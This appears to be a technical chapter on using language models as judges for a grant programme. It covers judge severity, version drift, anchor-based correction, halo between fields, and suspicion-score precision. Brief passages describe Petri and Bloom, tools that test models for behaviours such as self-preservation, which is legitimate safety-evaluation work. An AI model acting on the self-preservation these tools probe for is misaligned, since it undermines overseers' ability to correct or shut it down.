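An expected score can also be wrong if a number takes more than one token. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) describes such a failure in an appendix. A Qwen2.5-72B judge rated answers from 0 to 100 for coherence, and the study discarded any answer below 50. The judge wrote its scores one digit at a time, so a method that used only the first token recorded an 85 as an 8. Every answer would have scored below 50 and been discarded, with no error message. Nadaf found the problem in a test before scoring began and used written scores with constrained decoding instead.

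To compute the expected value of a two-digit score, software needs the probability of each first digit and of every second digit that could follow it. Commercial services usually report second-digit probabilities only for the first digit that the model generated. A scale from 0 to 9 avoids this problem if each score is a single token.

The software also has to find the token that contains the score. *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score* (2026) describes searching for the word "Score", because a judge's reasoning can contain other digits, as in "Step 2". In a function call, the field name shows where the score is. Gemini 2.5 Flash returned only the 20 most probable tokens at each position, so the same study had to assume a tiny probability for any score not among them.

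Many services no longer provide the probabilities. OpenAI removes them from GPT-6 models under the same conditions in which it removes the temperature setting. *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (2026) obtained usable probabilities from GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, but the other commercial services it tried either rejected the request or returned nothing usable. Calculating expected scores may therefore require an open model or an older commercial one.

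### Different judges

Sunkavalli's audit of essay scoring shows how much the choice of model can matter. He fixed the hypotheses and most of the analysis before collecting the data. Twelve models from Anthropic, Amazon, Meta and Qwen scored 977 Portuguese practice essays for the ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Eleven of them also scored 1,400 English school essays. Each model scored each of its essays at least three times at a temperature of 0.7. Including extra tests, the study took 110,571 calls and cost about $460.

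The judges differed enormously in severity. Llama 3.3 70B scored the ENEM essays 30 points higher than the human reference on average, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored them 189 points lower, a spread of 219 points. But all twelve judges' correlations with the human scores were between 0.47 and 0.56. These are five of them:

| Judge | Average difference from human scores | Correlation with human scores | Root mean squared error |
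|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +30 | 0.50 | 183 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −40 | 0.53 | 165 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −147 | 0.56 | 216 |
| Nova Lite | −148 | 0.47 | 216 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −189 | 0.53 | 243 |

Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Sonnet 4.6 have the same correlation, yet their average scores are 149 points apart.

Trained human raters differ much less. On the English essays, the two human raters' average scores differed by about 1% of the scale, while those of the most lenient and most severe model judges differed by 15% to 33%. Comparing two people with the extremes of eleven models exaggerates the contrast, so Sunkavalli also compared standard deviations. By that measure, the models' severity still varied 8 to 15 times as much as the human raters'.

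The audit divides the variation in the ENEM scores into its sources:

| Source of variation | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Essays on the same prompt | 13,716 | 56.7% |
| Essay prompts | 836 | 3.5% |
| Severity of the judge | 4,048 | 16.7% |
| Judges' disagreement about particular essays | 3,471 | 14.3% |
| Judges' disagreement about particular prompts | 245 | 1.0% |
| Repeated calls | 1,877 | 7.8% |

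The variance for repeated calls corresponds to a standard deviation of 43 points. By the formula above, a single score has a dependability of 13,716 / (13,716 + 1,877), or 0.88, and an average of three scores has a dependability of 0.96. When dependability was calculated for each judge separately, nine of the twelve reached 0.80 with one call and the other three with two. Setting the temperature to 0 removed between 38% and 100% of the chance variation, depending on the judge, and moved no judge's average by more than 9 points.

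These figures leave out the differences between judges. If the programme might have picked any of the twelve, the last four rows of the table all count as error, and their sum is 9,641. Asking one judge three times divides only the last row by three. Asking three different judges once each divides all four:

| Calls per essay | Error variance | Dependability |
|---|---|---|
| One judge, once | 9,641 | 0.59 |
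| One judge, three times | 8,390 | 0.62 |
| Three judges, once each | 3,214 | 0.81 |

Calling three judges once each is therefore much better than calling one judge three times, as long as the same three score every application. But averaging the scores can't remove an error that the judges share. The average of all twelve judges was 88 points below the human reference.

Repetition also didn't make the judges as accurate as people. On each of the four sets of English essays, Sunkavalli compared the error of the judges' three-call averages with the typical difference between the two human raters. The best judge's error was smaller than that difference on one set and larger on the other three. On the ENEM essays, subtracting Claude Sonnet 4.6's average difference of 189 points would reduce its error from 243 points to √(243² − 189²), or about 153, which comes from disagreement about individual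 essays.

A judge that is severe on one task may not be severe on another. When Sunkavalli reworded the Portuguese rubric, the judges stayed in nearly the same order of severity (rank correlation 0.89), but rewording the English rubric changed the order considerably (0.56). Asking for one overall score for an ENEM essay instead of five separate scores also made some judges stricter and others more lenient.

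All twelve models ran on one platform, Amazon Bedrock. Most were cheap or mid-range, and stronger models have since come out. A 100-token limit left no room for written reasoning before the score. The ENEM reference scores come from websites where students submit practice essays, with no information about who scored the essays. The claim that most judges are too severe relies on these reference scores, but they don't affect the 219-point spread.

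### New versions of the same judge

The audit included five changes from an older model to a newer one, and all five shifted severity on the ENEM essays by more than chance could explain:

| Older model | Newer model | Change in average score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite | Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
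| Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

The two Sonnet updates went in opposite directions, so the effect of one update can't be used to predict the effect of the next. Agreement with human scores changed in four of the five cases, although Sunkavalli had expected only severity to shift. Because he used hosted models, changes in the provider's software may have contributed.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) avoided that problem by running fixed copies of open models. Three pairs of older and newer versions scored machine-learning research proposals, and the change from the older version to the newer one was different in each pair.

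Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5 by about a third of a standard deviation. Gemma 4 was stricter than Gemma 3 on weak proposals but more lenient on strong ones, so the changes partly cancelled out in the average. Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of proposals the same score. It still wrote comments specific to each proposal and could list the defects, but its scores no longer reflected them. Rewording the prompt partly restored the differences in scores, and the problem did not appear when the same model reviewed code.

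A programme that selected the top 30% of proposals would have replaced 37% of its selection after the Qwen update, 39% after Gemma's and 59% after Mistral's. Some of this turnover is chance, because repeated runs of the same version also select different proposals. The updates themselves added 12 percentage points of turnover for Qwen, 35 for Gemma and 14 for Mistral.

Zhang and Yang propose testing a new version on a small set of items before using it. The test asks three questions in order:

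| Question | Warning sign | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Can the judge still tell items apart? | More than half the scores are identical, or sound and flawed items score almost the same | Do not use the new version |
| Has the ranking changed? | The two versions agree less with each other than either does with itself | Score everything again, or keep the old version |
| Has the whole scale moved? | More than 10% of items cross the cut-off | Adjust the scores |

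Zhang and Yang set these thresholds after seeing much of their data, so the exact values are provisional. The categories also overlap. Under the second test, all three updates changed the ranking, although Zhang and Yang class Qwen's update as mainly a shift of the whole scale.

They then applied the fixed thresholds to GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. On 48 test items, GPT-5.5 was stricter by 0.45 standard deviations, and under the rule, the scores should be adjusted. On a larger set of proposals, the shift was 0.73 standard deviations, and the two versions' scores fell on opposite sides of the cut-off for 33% of proposals. Adjusting the scores reduced this to 19%.

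Some providers offer dated versions that should stay the same, so a programme can choose when to change, but providers eventually retire these versions too. OpenAI plans to shut down the version of GPT-5.1 dated 13 November 2025 on 1 April 2027. During his audit, Sunkavalli lost access to Claude Sonnet 4 between the Portuguese and English essays, so only eleven judges scored the English ones.

### Correcting and monitoring a judge with anchor items

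The simplest way to correct severity is to compare the judge's scores with human scores on a set of anchor items. If the judge averages 12 points below the programme's staff on 30 anchor applications, the programme adds 12 points to every score. Sunkavalli tested this on the ENEM data after completing his planned analysis, drawing anchors at random and measuring the error on other essays:

| Correction | Average error of the judges (root mean squared) |
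|---|---|
| None | 191 |
| Offset from 10 anchors | 167 |
| Offset from 30 anchors | 162 |
| Offset from 100 anchors | 160 |
| Straight-line adjustment from 100 anchors | 154 |

Ten anchors were enough to get most of the benefit. The straight-line adjustment, which can stretch the scale as well as shift it, was not clearly better than the plain offset. A more flexible method that matched the two score distributions did worse, with an error of 178, because it fitted chance features of the anchors.

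The correction matters most at a cut-off. With a pass mark of 600, Nova Lite wrongly failed 56% of all essays and wrongly passed 1%. After its scores were corrected with an offset estimated from 100 anchors, it wrongly failed 10% and wrongly passed 16%. That is a large improvement, but 26% of essays were still misclassified. Sunkavalli concludes that none of the judges is fit to make pass-or-fail decisions alone.

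A single offset may also be wrong for part of the scale. On the ENEM essays, the judges scored the weakest fifth an average of 62 points above the human reference and the strongest fifth 216 points below it. Some of this gap is an artefact, because the essays with the highest human scores include some that people overrated by chance. To remove this effect, Sunkavalli grouped the English essays by one human rater's scores and compared the judges with the other rater. The judges still compressed the scale on two of the four sets, but they did not compress it on the third and stretched it on the fourth. The grant programme should therefore choose anchors of low, medium and high quality and check whether they need the same correction.

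Anchors can also reveal a new model version. If the average quality score drops between two rounds, either the applications got worse or the judge changed. The anchors stay the same, so only a change in the judge can systematically move their scores. Sunkavalli simulated scoring 20 anchors with both versions and testing whether the average difference was zero. This test detected each of the four larger shifts in the table of updates at least 86% of the time. Detecting the 19-point shift between the two Opus models required about 100 anchors. A new offset estimated from 100 anchors reduced the false 133-point decline between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 to almost nothing on average.

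Checking for changes after every new score requires a different test from checking once. A conventional significance test has a 5% chance of a false alarm each time it is run, so repeating it makes a false alarm increasingly likely. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) simulated this repeated testing and found false alarms in 75% of the runs in which nothing had changed.

In Li's alternative, the monitor starts with one unit of imaginary money. Each time the judge rescores an anchor, the monitor bets that the gap between the judge's score and the human score has moved away from its original average. If the judge hasn't changed, the bets are fair, and the chance that the money ever reaches 20 units is at most 1 in 20, no matter how often anyone checks the total. If the judge has changed, the money tends to grow until it triggers an alarm.

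This method detected a switch from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash in all 60 runs, and never attributed it to a change in the texts. When Li instead made the judge's prompt stricter, the method correctly attributed the change to the judge in 110 of 120 runs. A grant programme with two rounds a year can rescore 100 anchors before each round opens, instead of monitoring continuously, and set a new offset if the judge has changed.

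## Scoring several attributes in one call

The grant programme's record looks like four measurements of an application, but they all come from one call. The model works from a single reading of the text, so a feature it likes or dislikes can affect every field. It also generates the fields in order, and each score becomes part of the input for the next. For an application *x*, the probability of a complete record is

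$$P(s,r,q,a\mid x)=P(s\mid x)\,P(r\mid x,s)\,P(q\mid x,s,r)\,P(a\mid x,s,r,q)$$

where *s*, *r*, *q* and *a* are the scores for suspicion, relevance, quality and AI likelihood. Only the suspicion score is independent of the other scores. With four separate calls, every score would depend on the text and its own prompt alone. But a model that favours fluent writing could still favour it in all four calls.

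### Halo and true correlation

Scores for different attributes can correlate because the attributes themselves do. Applicants who plan their research carefully may also read the call for applications carefully, so higher-quality applications may also be more relevant. Halo is the correlation between a rater's scores on different attributes beyond what the items themselves explain.

The plain correlation between two fields is a poor measure of halo, as an invented example shows. Suppose true relevance and true quality each have a variance of 100 and correlate at 0.30. Halo, the judge's overall impression of an application, adds the same error to both scores, with a variance of 50. Each score also has its own unrelated error with a variance of 50. The scores then correlate at (30 + 50)/200, or 0.40, which is close to the true 0.30. But the errors correlate at 50/100, or 0.50, so an application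 that the judge overrates on quality will probably be overrated on relevance too.

Nobody knows an essay's true merits, so Sunkavalli estimated halo with a statistical model in his audit of essay scoring. The model predicts each score from the essay's overall level, the judge's severity and the attribute's difficulty. Halo is the average correlation between different attributes' residuals, which are the differences between the actual and predicted scores. The judges scored all five attributes of each Brazilian essay in one call. Halo averaged 0.26 and ranged from 0.15 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 to 0.49 for Nova 2 Lite. These three judges' total scores correlated almost equally well with the human scores, so that correlation did not reveal the difference in halo.

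Sunkavalli then had six cheap judges rescore 125 of the essays, with a separate call for each attribute. Median halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and halo fell for five of the six judges. He added this test after completing his planned analysis. The test measured only halo, so it does not show that the separate scores were more accurate.

Whether judges show more halo than trained people is unresolved. The planned comparison suggested that they do, but it set judges scoring Portuguese essays against people scoring English ones. Sunkavalli therefore had the judges score the same two sets of English essays as the human raters, on the same attributes, and estimated everyone's halo together. The result reversed:

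| Comparison | Judges | Trained human raters |
|---|---|---|
| Different essays | 0.15 to 0.49 | 0.00 to 0.07 on one English set, 0.26 on the other |
| Same essays, set 7 | 0.07 to 0.36 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Same essays, set 8 | 0.27 to 0.58 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

The human raters' halo estimates rose sharply between the two analyses, although their scores had not changed. These estimates therefore depend heavily on which raters the statistical model includes, so figures from different studies are not comparable. Sunkavalli ran the second comparison after he knew the first result, and he wants a new study planned in advance before anyone draws a conclusion.

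### The order of the fields

Researchers have known since at least 2024 that earlier scores influence later ones. In *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024) had GPT-4 rate news summaries on coherence, consistency with the source, fluency and relevance, in that order and in one reply. Its scores for coherence and consistency correlated at 0.979, compared with 0.315 for the human experts' scores. Some of GPT-4's correlation could have come from a single impression of the summary that affected both scores, rather than from the earlier score influencing the later one.

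Their other experiment isolates the effect of position better. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored the same four attributes each time, with coherence placed first, second, third or fourth. The rank correlation between its coherence scores and the experts' was 0.400 when coherence came first, 0.391 when second, 0.359 when third and 0.368 when fourth. The loss is small, and both models date from 2023.

More recently, Kapetanovic and colleagues found that judges mostly gave lower scores when the prompt contained an unrelated earlier score. The average drop was 0.05 points on code reviews, compared with 0.28 to 0.34 on stories, factual answers and summaries, so the effect may depend on the type of text. However, the earlier score was for the same attribute, and the judge had not produced it in the same reply.

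If the provider sorts the grant programme's fields alphabetically, ai_likelihood comes before quality, and a high AI likelihood could then lower the quality score. The programme could test this by scoring 200 applications with the fields in two orders and repeating one of the runs for comparison.

### One rule among many

The other criteria in a prompt can affect the verdict on one criterion even if their own verdicts play no part. In *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) had six models check 500 exchanges between users and AI assistants against 57 rules, simplified from OpenAI's published rules for its models. Each model checked each exchange against all the rules in one call and against each rule in a separate call. In one exchange, a user asked whether melatonin was safe for a ten-year-old, and the assistant suggested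 trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 found that this broke the rule against giving regulated advice when it checked that rule alone, but found no violation when it checked all 57 together.

Giving the judge the full list of rules significantly changed the violation rate for 65% to 79% of the rules, depending on the model, and almost always lowered it. Many of the largest changes were for style rules, such as a rule to be warm, but judges also became more lenient on rules about preventing serious harm.

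Liao and colleagues call a judge inconsistent if its verdict on the whole list differs from the most severe of its separate verdicts:

$$Y_C(x)\neq\max_i Y_{c_i}(x)$$

Here *Y<sub>C</sub>* is the verdict on the whole list and *Y<sub>c<sub>i</sub></sub>* is the separate verdict on rule *i*. Each verdict is 1 for a violation, ½ for "unsure" and 0 for no violation. The share of exchanges with inconsistent verdicts rose from 10–30% with two rules to 40–80% with all 57.

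Some of this rise may come from chance errors adding up. If a judge checked each rule in a separate call and wrongly found a violation 1% of the time, independently for each rule, it would condemn about 2% of harmless exchanges with two rules and 44% with 57. The comparison of individual rules is better evidence of leniency, because errors do not add up there. It still does not show which verdict was right, since there were no reference labels. A judge that considers one rule alone may be too strict, for example because it overlooks a legitimate conflict with another rule.

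Requiring a verdict on every rule reduced inconsistency for three models but increased it for Claude Haiku 5.5 and Muse-Glimmer-30B. The overall verdict nearly always matched the individual verdicts listed in the same reply, so the inconsistency came from changes in the individual verdicts, not from how the judges combined them. A schema that forces a value for every field is a similar requirement, so it can't be expected to make scores from one call match scores from separate calls.

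Two other remedies worked better. Training Gemma-4-31B to match its own separate verdicts reduced inconsistency from 71% to 38%. The second remedy was an automated procedure that rewrote the rules. Its two best versions added explicit priorities and exceptions. They made 18% and 21% of exchanges consistent that were previously inconsistent, and made 4% inconsistent. If the grant programme puts several warning signs in one suspicion field, it should therefore state which ones outweigh the others.

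### One criterion at a time or the whole rubric

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared separate calls with a single call and did not find that separate calls were generally more accurate. In September 2026, three inexpensive models scored items from nine collections that included chemistry answers, learners' essays and chatbot dialogues. Each model judged one criterion per call and then, eight days later, all of an item's criteria in one call. Both runs used the same wording for the criteria, and the researchers compared the results with human labels.

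In 16 of the 27 comparisons, the two approaches' accuracy was within five percentage points of each other, and seven comparisons were inconclusive. The other four showed a difference, but only two remained significant after a correction for the number of comparisons. Both were on learners' essays, where scoring all the criteria together raised the accuracy of GPT-5.6 Luna by 5.9 points and that of Gemini 3.8 Flash by 6.1.

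Changes in severity may explain these gains. Luna scored the essays an average of 1.28 levels below the human labels with separate calls and 1.05 levels below with one call. Gemini's gap shrank from 0.77 to 0.67. Both judges had been too strict, so becoming more lenient, as in the study by Liao and colleagues, made them more accurate. However, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash became slightly stricter, and Luna's accuracy fell from 44.6% to 32.6% on cohesion even as it rose from 13.2% to 30.6% on syntax. The model names did not specify fixed versions, so an update between the runs could also have contributed to the differences.

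These results are consistent with Sunkavalli's finding that separate calls reduce halo. A judge can be as accurate on each criterion in a single call as in separate calls, but make errors on different criteria for the same item more often in the single call.

Separate calls did better in another task, rating how much each field in an extracted record could be trusted. In *Real-Time Trustworthiness Scoring for LLM Structured Outputs and Data Extraction* (Goh and Mueller, 2026), GPT-4.1-mini consistently detected wrong values better with one call per field than with a single call for all fields. Goh and Mueller suggest that a single call has to divide the model's limited processing capacity among the fields.

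Goh and Mueller's records had up to 56 fields, while the items in Rao and Callison-Burch's study had at most ten criteria. That could explain the different results, but so could the models or the task, since an extracted value can be checked directly against the document. Goh and Mueller work for Cleanlab, which developed a competing method that makes five calls with different prompts instead of splitting the record into fields. In their tests, it outperformed both arrangements and used less computation than one call per field.

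### Testing whether two fields measure different things

Scoring each field in a separate call does not guarantee that the fields measure different attributes. The standard test is the multitrait-multimethod matrix, which Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske introduced in 1959. It requires at least two attributes and at least two ways of measuring them. For the grant programme, the attributes are the four fields, and the methods could be two judges that each score the same applications with a separate call per field.

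The matrix contains the correlation between every pair of scores. In this invented example, the numbers 1 and 2 stand for the judges, and the values in brackets are the correlations between two runs of the same judge:

| | Suspicion 1 | Relevance 1 | Quality 1 | AI 1 | Suspicion 2 | Relevance 2 | Quality 2 | AI 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicion 1 | (0.90) | | | | | | | |
| Relevance 1 | −0.20 | (0.92) | | | | | | |
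| Quality 1 | −0.35 | 0.45 | (0.90) | | | | | |
| AI 1 | 0.80 | −0.15 | −0.30 | (0.91) | | | | |
| Suspicion 2 | **0.66** | −0.15 | −0.28 | 0.68 | (0.89) | | | |
| Relevance 2 | −0.14 | **0.75** | 0.30 | −0.12 | −0.22 | (0.93) | | |
| Quality 2 | −0.27 | 0.32 | **0.62** | −0.25 | −0.38 | 0.50 | (0.88) | |
| AI 2 | 0.67 | −0.13 | −0.24 | **0.70** | 0.82 | −0.16 | −0.33 | (0.90) |

The bold values are the correlations between the two judges' scores for the same attribute. *Occupational Safety within Non-Routine Manufacturing Processes* (2025) uses the matrix to evaluate ergonomic assessments and sets out Campbell and Fiske's criteria. By these criteria, the values in brackets should be the highest in the matrix, and each bold value should be higher than the correlations between different attributes, whether the scores come from the same judge or different judges.

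The scores distinguish relevance from quality. The two judges' relevance scores correlate at 0.75, while one judge's relevance scores and the other's quality scores correlate at only 0.30 or 0.32, depending on which judge supplies which score. Within each judge, relevance and quality correlate more strongly, at 0.45 and 0.50. This difference suggests some halo effect, because an error peculiar to one judge can raise the correlation between that judge's own scores but not their correlation with another judge's.

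The scores do not clearly separate suspicion from AI likelihood. Judge 1's suspicion score predicts Judge 2's AI likelihood score (0.67) as well as it predicts Judge 2's suspicion score (0.66). Within each judge, the two scores correlate at 0.80 or more. The second score therefore adds little information, and the programme may be counting the same evidence twice.

An average can hide this kind of overlap. *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023) uses the matrix to check whether personality tests measure separate traits in language models. It compares each trait's correlation across two tests with the other correlations in the same row or column, and requires an average difference of more than 0.40. Suspicion would pass in the invented table because its bold value is 0.66 and the six other correlations across judges average 0.09. That average is low because the negative correlations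 offset the two high ones, so the programme should also check the largest of the six correlations.

The matrix doesn't show why two fields overlap. The judges may treat artificial-sounding prose as a sign of fraud, or applicants with invented partners may really use AI more often. To find out, the programme could write test applications that each have only one of the two attributes, such as an AI-written application with a real partner and a human-written one with an invented partner. If the first gets the higher suspicion score, writing style is affecting that score.

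Two language models are also not very different methods. On all seven of Rao and Callison-Burch's collections with graded scales, the model judges agreed more with one another than with the human labels. Having a human panel score a few hundred applications would be a better second method for suspicion, relevance and quality.

### The cost of separate calls

Scoring attributes in separate calls increases the cost by less than it increases the number of requests. In Rao and Callison-Burch's comparison, judging one criterion at a time required 4.9 times as many requests, but cost 1.82 times as much for Luna, 1.79 times for Gemini and 1.23 times for DeepSeek. Much of the cost comes from the reasoning and explanations the model generates for each criterion, whether it judges them together or separately. Providers also charge less for the opening of a prompt if they have recently processed the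 same text.

The prompts in that study put the criterion before the text, so this discount rarely covered the text. The grant programme could put the application first and the field's definition last, which might reduce the cost of reading the same application four times. This would change the prompt, so the scores would need checking again.

How much the programme gains depends on how it uses the scores. Suppose it adds the relevance and quality scores, each with a typical error of 10 points (again an invented figure). If the errors correlate at 0.31, the sum has a typical error of 16.2 points. Reducing the correlation to 0.16 lowers this only to 15.2. Halo does more harm when each field leads to a different decision. If a low opinion of the writing also raises the suspicion score, staff will investigate honest applicants for fraud because of their poor writing.

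The case for separate calls is therefore strongest for suspicion and AI likelihood. Separate calls also let the programme leave out information that a field does not need, such as the text of the call for applications when it asks about AI likelihood. Relevance and quality could share a call if, in a trial on 200 applications, scoring them separately neither weakens the correlation between them nor brings them closer to the panel's scores. Any field that moves to its own call needs a new cut-off, because the judge may be stricter when it scores that field alone.

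## Suspicion scores

If an application gives two founding dates for the same partner, the contradiction is in the text, but how suspicious it looks also depends on the judge. The judge may take into account that organisations sometimes re-register, or may have instructions to watch for invented partners. A suspicion score therefore reflects the judge's response as well as the text, and that response can mean at least three things.

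Suppose a university asks for 2 million euros, payable in advance, to store the seeds of rare grasses in a disused salt mine. The partner has a registration number, and the dates and budget are consistent. A judge could reasonably give any of these scores out of 100 (the case is invented):

| Question | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| How likely is fraud? | 5 | Nothing in the application points to it |
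| How much harm would fraud do? | 90 | The programme would lose 2 million euros at once |
| How strange is the application? | 60 | Few applicants want to use a salt mine |

Separate scores for the probability of fraud, the possible loss and strangeness are more useful than one score that mixes them. A 5% chance of losing 2 million euros is an expected loss of 100,000 euros, while a 60% chance of losing 20,000 is an expected loss of 12,000. The programme might therefore check the university's application first, although the smaller one is much more likely to be fraudulent. Strangeness doesn't enter this calculation, but it might be a reason to find a reviewer who knows about seed storage.

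Existing systems use all three meanings. *ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) asked models for the probability that an email was phishing (an attempt to trick people into giving up passwords or money). For content moderation, *Dialectal Toxicity Detection* (Faisal, Rahman and Anastasopoulos, 2024) gave its judges a rubric that measures severity, from 1 for a harmless statement to 5 for threats or incitement to violence.

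Petri, an open-source tool originally from Anthropic, scores several meanings of "suspicious" separately. One model tests another in conversation, and a third scores the transcript. Petri's *Scorer* documentation page lists one field for behaviour that is concretely concerning or dangerous, one for behaviour that is bizarre, and one for anything that needs attention for any reason. Another field records whether the situation was high-stakes. According to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, the current version has 38 fields, each scored from 1 to 10.

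### Models that rate conversations

Clio, Anthropic's system for studying how people use Claude, has a single field for concern. The model is prompted to rate how concerning or potentially harmful a conversation is "from a safety perspective" (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024). A conversation scored 1 is completely benign, like a chat about favourite books. A 3 may warrant a closer look, a 4 probably needs review and a 5 needs immediate review.

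The upper points of the scale describe what a reviewer should do, so they depend on the company's priorities as well as the conversation. They also cover more than wrongdoing, since the prompt's example of a 4 is a conversation about possible self-harm. Its example of a 5 is an explicit threat of violence or illegal activity. A company that wants to help the first person and ban the second can't rely on the number alone.

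To test the scores, Anthropic's staff rated 200 conversations themselves. Their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.84 with Claude's scores. Half of the conversations came from a random sample, and automated safety tools had already flagged the other half. This mixture contains many clear-cut cases at both ends of the scale, which makes a high correlation easier to reach than on ordinary traffic.

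Bloom, another tool from Anthropic, measures one chosen behaviour at a time. It generates test conversations to bring out a behaviour such as self-preservation in a model, and a judge scores how strongly the behaviour appears from 1 to 10. The main result is the share of conversations that score 7 or more. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) compares eleven judges' scores with hand labels for 40 transcripts. Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest rank correlation with the labels, 0.86, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 0.75.

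The 0.86 figure comes from only 40 transcripts and has a margin of error from roughly 0.75 to 0.92, so part of Opus's lead could be chance. Gupta and colleagues also point out that they refined the prompts by studying these two models' mistakes, which probably helped both. Opus agreed with people most consistently on very low and very high scores. The few large disagreements involved technical transcripts or borderline behaviour, with no systematic pattern.

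They also had judges score the same transcripts five times. Claude Sonnet 4's scores almost never changed, while GPT-5's varied much more, especially on transcripts with high average scores. With a cut-off at 7, the same conversation could count as a case of the behaviour on one GPT-5 run and not on the next.

### Precision, recall and the base rate

A correlation does not tell the grant programme how many honest applicants it would investigate. Suppose it has scored 10,000 applications over several rounds, and 1% are fraudulent. The judge flags 80% of the fraudulent applications and 5% of the honest ones (all figures invented):

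| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Honest | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 575 | 9,425 | 10,000 |

Recall is the share of fraudulent applications that the judge flags, 80/100, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of honest applications that it flags, 495/9,900, or 5%. Precision is the share of flagged applications that are fraudulent, 80/575, or about 14%, so roughly six out of seven flagged applicants are honest.

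Overall accuracy hides this problem. The judge classifies 94.9% of the applications correctly, but a program that never flagged anyone would classify 99% correctly.

With base rate π, recall *R* and false positive rate *F*, the general formula is

$$\text{Precision}=\frac{\pi R}{\pi R+(1-\pi)F}$$

If half the applications were fraudulent, the same judge would flag 4,000 fraudulent and 250 honest ones, and its precision would be 94%. Tests on collections with equal numbers of good and bad texts can therefore make a judge look far more useful than it is in practice.

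*Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models* (Hasan, BusiReddyGari et al., 2025) reports accuracies between 88% and 95% for three models on 2,000 emails, half of them phishing. With the same prompt on a second set that was 10% phishing, precision was 68% for Claude Sonnet 4, 58% for GPT-4o and 34% for Grok-3. These precision figures are rough because the second set had only 20 phishing emails.

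Newer systems can have the same problem if they are given little of the text. *JEV vs. LLMs* (Malik, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) tested three language models and Jev, a model that returns a decision instead of prose, on 1,500 emails, about half of them phishing. The systems received each email's sender, subject line, length, number of spelling errors and a few similar details, but not the message itself. Jev did best, with an accuracy of 79.7%, a recall of 98.0% and a precision of 71.4%. These figures imply that it flagged 290 of the 760 legitimate emails, or 38%. If only 1% of emails were phishing, about 2.5% of its flags would be right.

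The language models in that test had to return a label, a confidence between 0 and 1 and a short reason. The confidence referred to the label, so Malik and colleagues converted it to a phishing probability before comparing emails. A "legitimate" label with confidence 0.95 became a probability of 0.05. Sorting by the original confidence would have put emails labelled legitimate with high confidence next to those labelled phishing with high confidence.

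Results on money laundering are no better. In *AMLworld-Compact* (2026), most language models without task-specific examples flagged nearly three times as many transactions as were illicit, so little more than a third of their flags could have been right. A conventional machine-learning model had a precision of 84.8% but missed more illicit transactions than the language models did, with a recall of 56.8%. The language models could find cases that it missed, but they also flagged many harmless transactions that it had scored low.

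Missing evidence may be part of the difficulty. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026) measured performance by F1, which combines precision and recall and is high only when both are high. A language model that saw only the limited details of each alert scored 0.41, lower than the conventional classifiers, the best of which scored 0.56. A system that also retrieved evidence and checked the model's reasoning scored 0.62. For the grant programme, giving the judge an extract from the company register might therefore help more than rewording the question.

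### Ranking and thresholds

A judge can rank applications well even if the absolute values of its scores are meaningless. Suppose it scores every honest application between 70 and 80 and every fraudulent one between 85 and 90. Staff who read from the top of the list would find all the frauds first. But a rule to investigate everything above 50 would flag every applicant, and it would be wrong to read a score of 85 as an 85% chance of fraud.

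Petri's developers recommend treating the scores as relative. Anthropic describes them as a way to search and filter for the most interesting transcripts. Meridian Labs' *Interpreting Results* advises looking at differences between runs, because judges are fairly consistent within one rubric but imperfectly calibrated across fields. If the rubric changes, both runs in a comparison need to be rescored.

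Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) gives another reason not to treat a model's average concern score as an absolute measure of its behaviour. The average depends on how many test scenarios could provoke the behaviour, and that number is largely arbitrary. A suspicion average for a whole grant round would similarly depend on who applied.

Thresholds also don't transfer between judges. Apollo Research (2026) had 16 models rate, from 1 to 10, the severity of failures in 2,904 records of AI coding agents at work. Some models, such as Gemini 2.5 Flash, tended to score more severely, while Claude Sonnet and Opus models scored more conservatively. A threshold of 7 would therefore raise different numbers of alerts on the same records, depending on the model.

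Even with a single judge, a cut-off can perform worse than planned. Bista and colleagues collected 39,935 emails and chose cut-offs meant to flag at most 1% of legitimate ones. On new emails, the cut-off for Claude Sonnet 4 flagged 4.0% of legitimate ones. Claude's scores fell on only 11 values, with none between 0.3 and 0.7, which left few cut-offs to choose from. Two standard ways of recalibrating the scores changed nothing, because they kept the emails in the same order and left the same ones above the cut-off.

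Four of the cut-offs available with Claude's scores gave these results on the test emails. The last column applies the measured error rates to a mailbox in which 1% of emails are unwanted:

| False positive rate | Recall | Precision if 1% are unwanted |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 72.9% | 79% |
| 0.8% | 87.5% | 52% |
| 4.0% | 93.8% | 19% |
| 6.0% | 97.0% | 14% |

Going from the second row to the third catches six more unwanted emails in every hundred but increases false alarms fivefold. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a missed email could do and how many false alarms staff can handle.

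To choose a cut-off more reliably, Bista and colleagues used conformal calibration, which compares each new score with the scores of texts known to be legitimate:

$$p(x)=\frac{1+\text{number of legitimate texts scoring at least } s(x)}{n+1}$$

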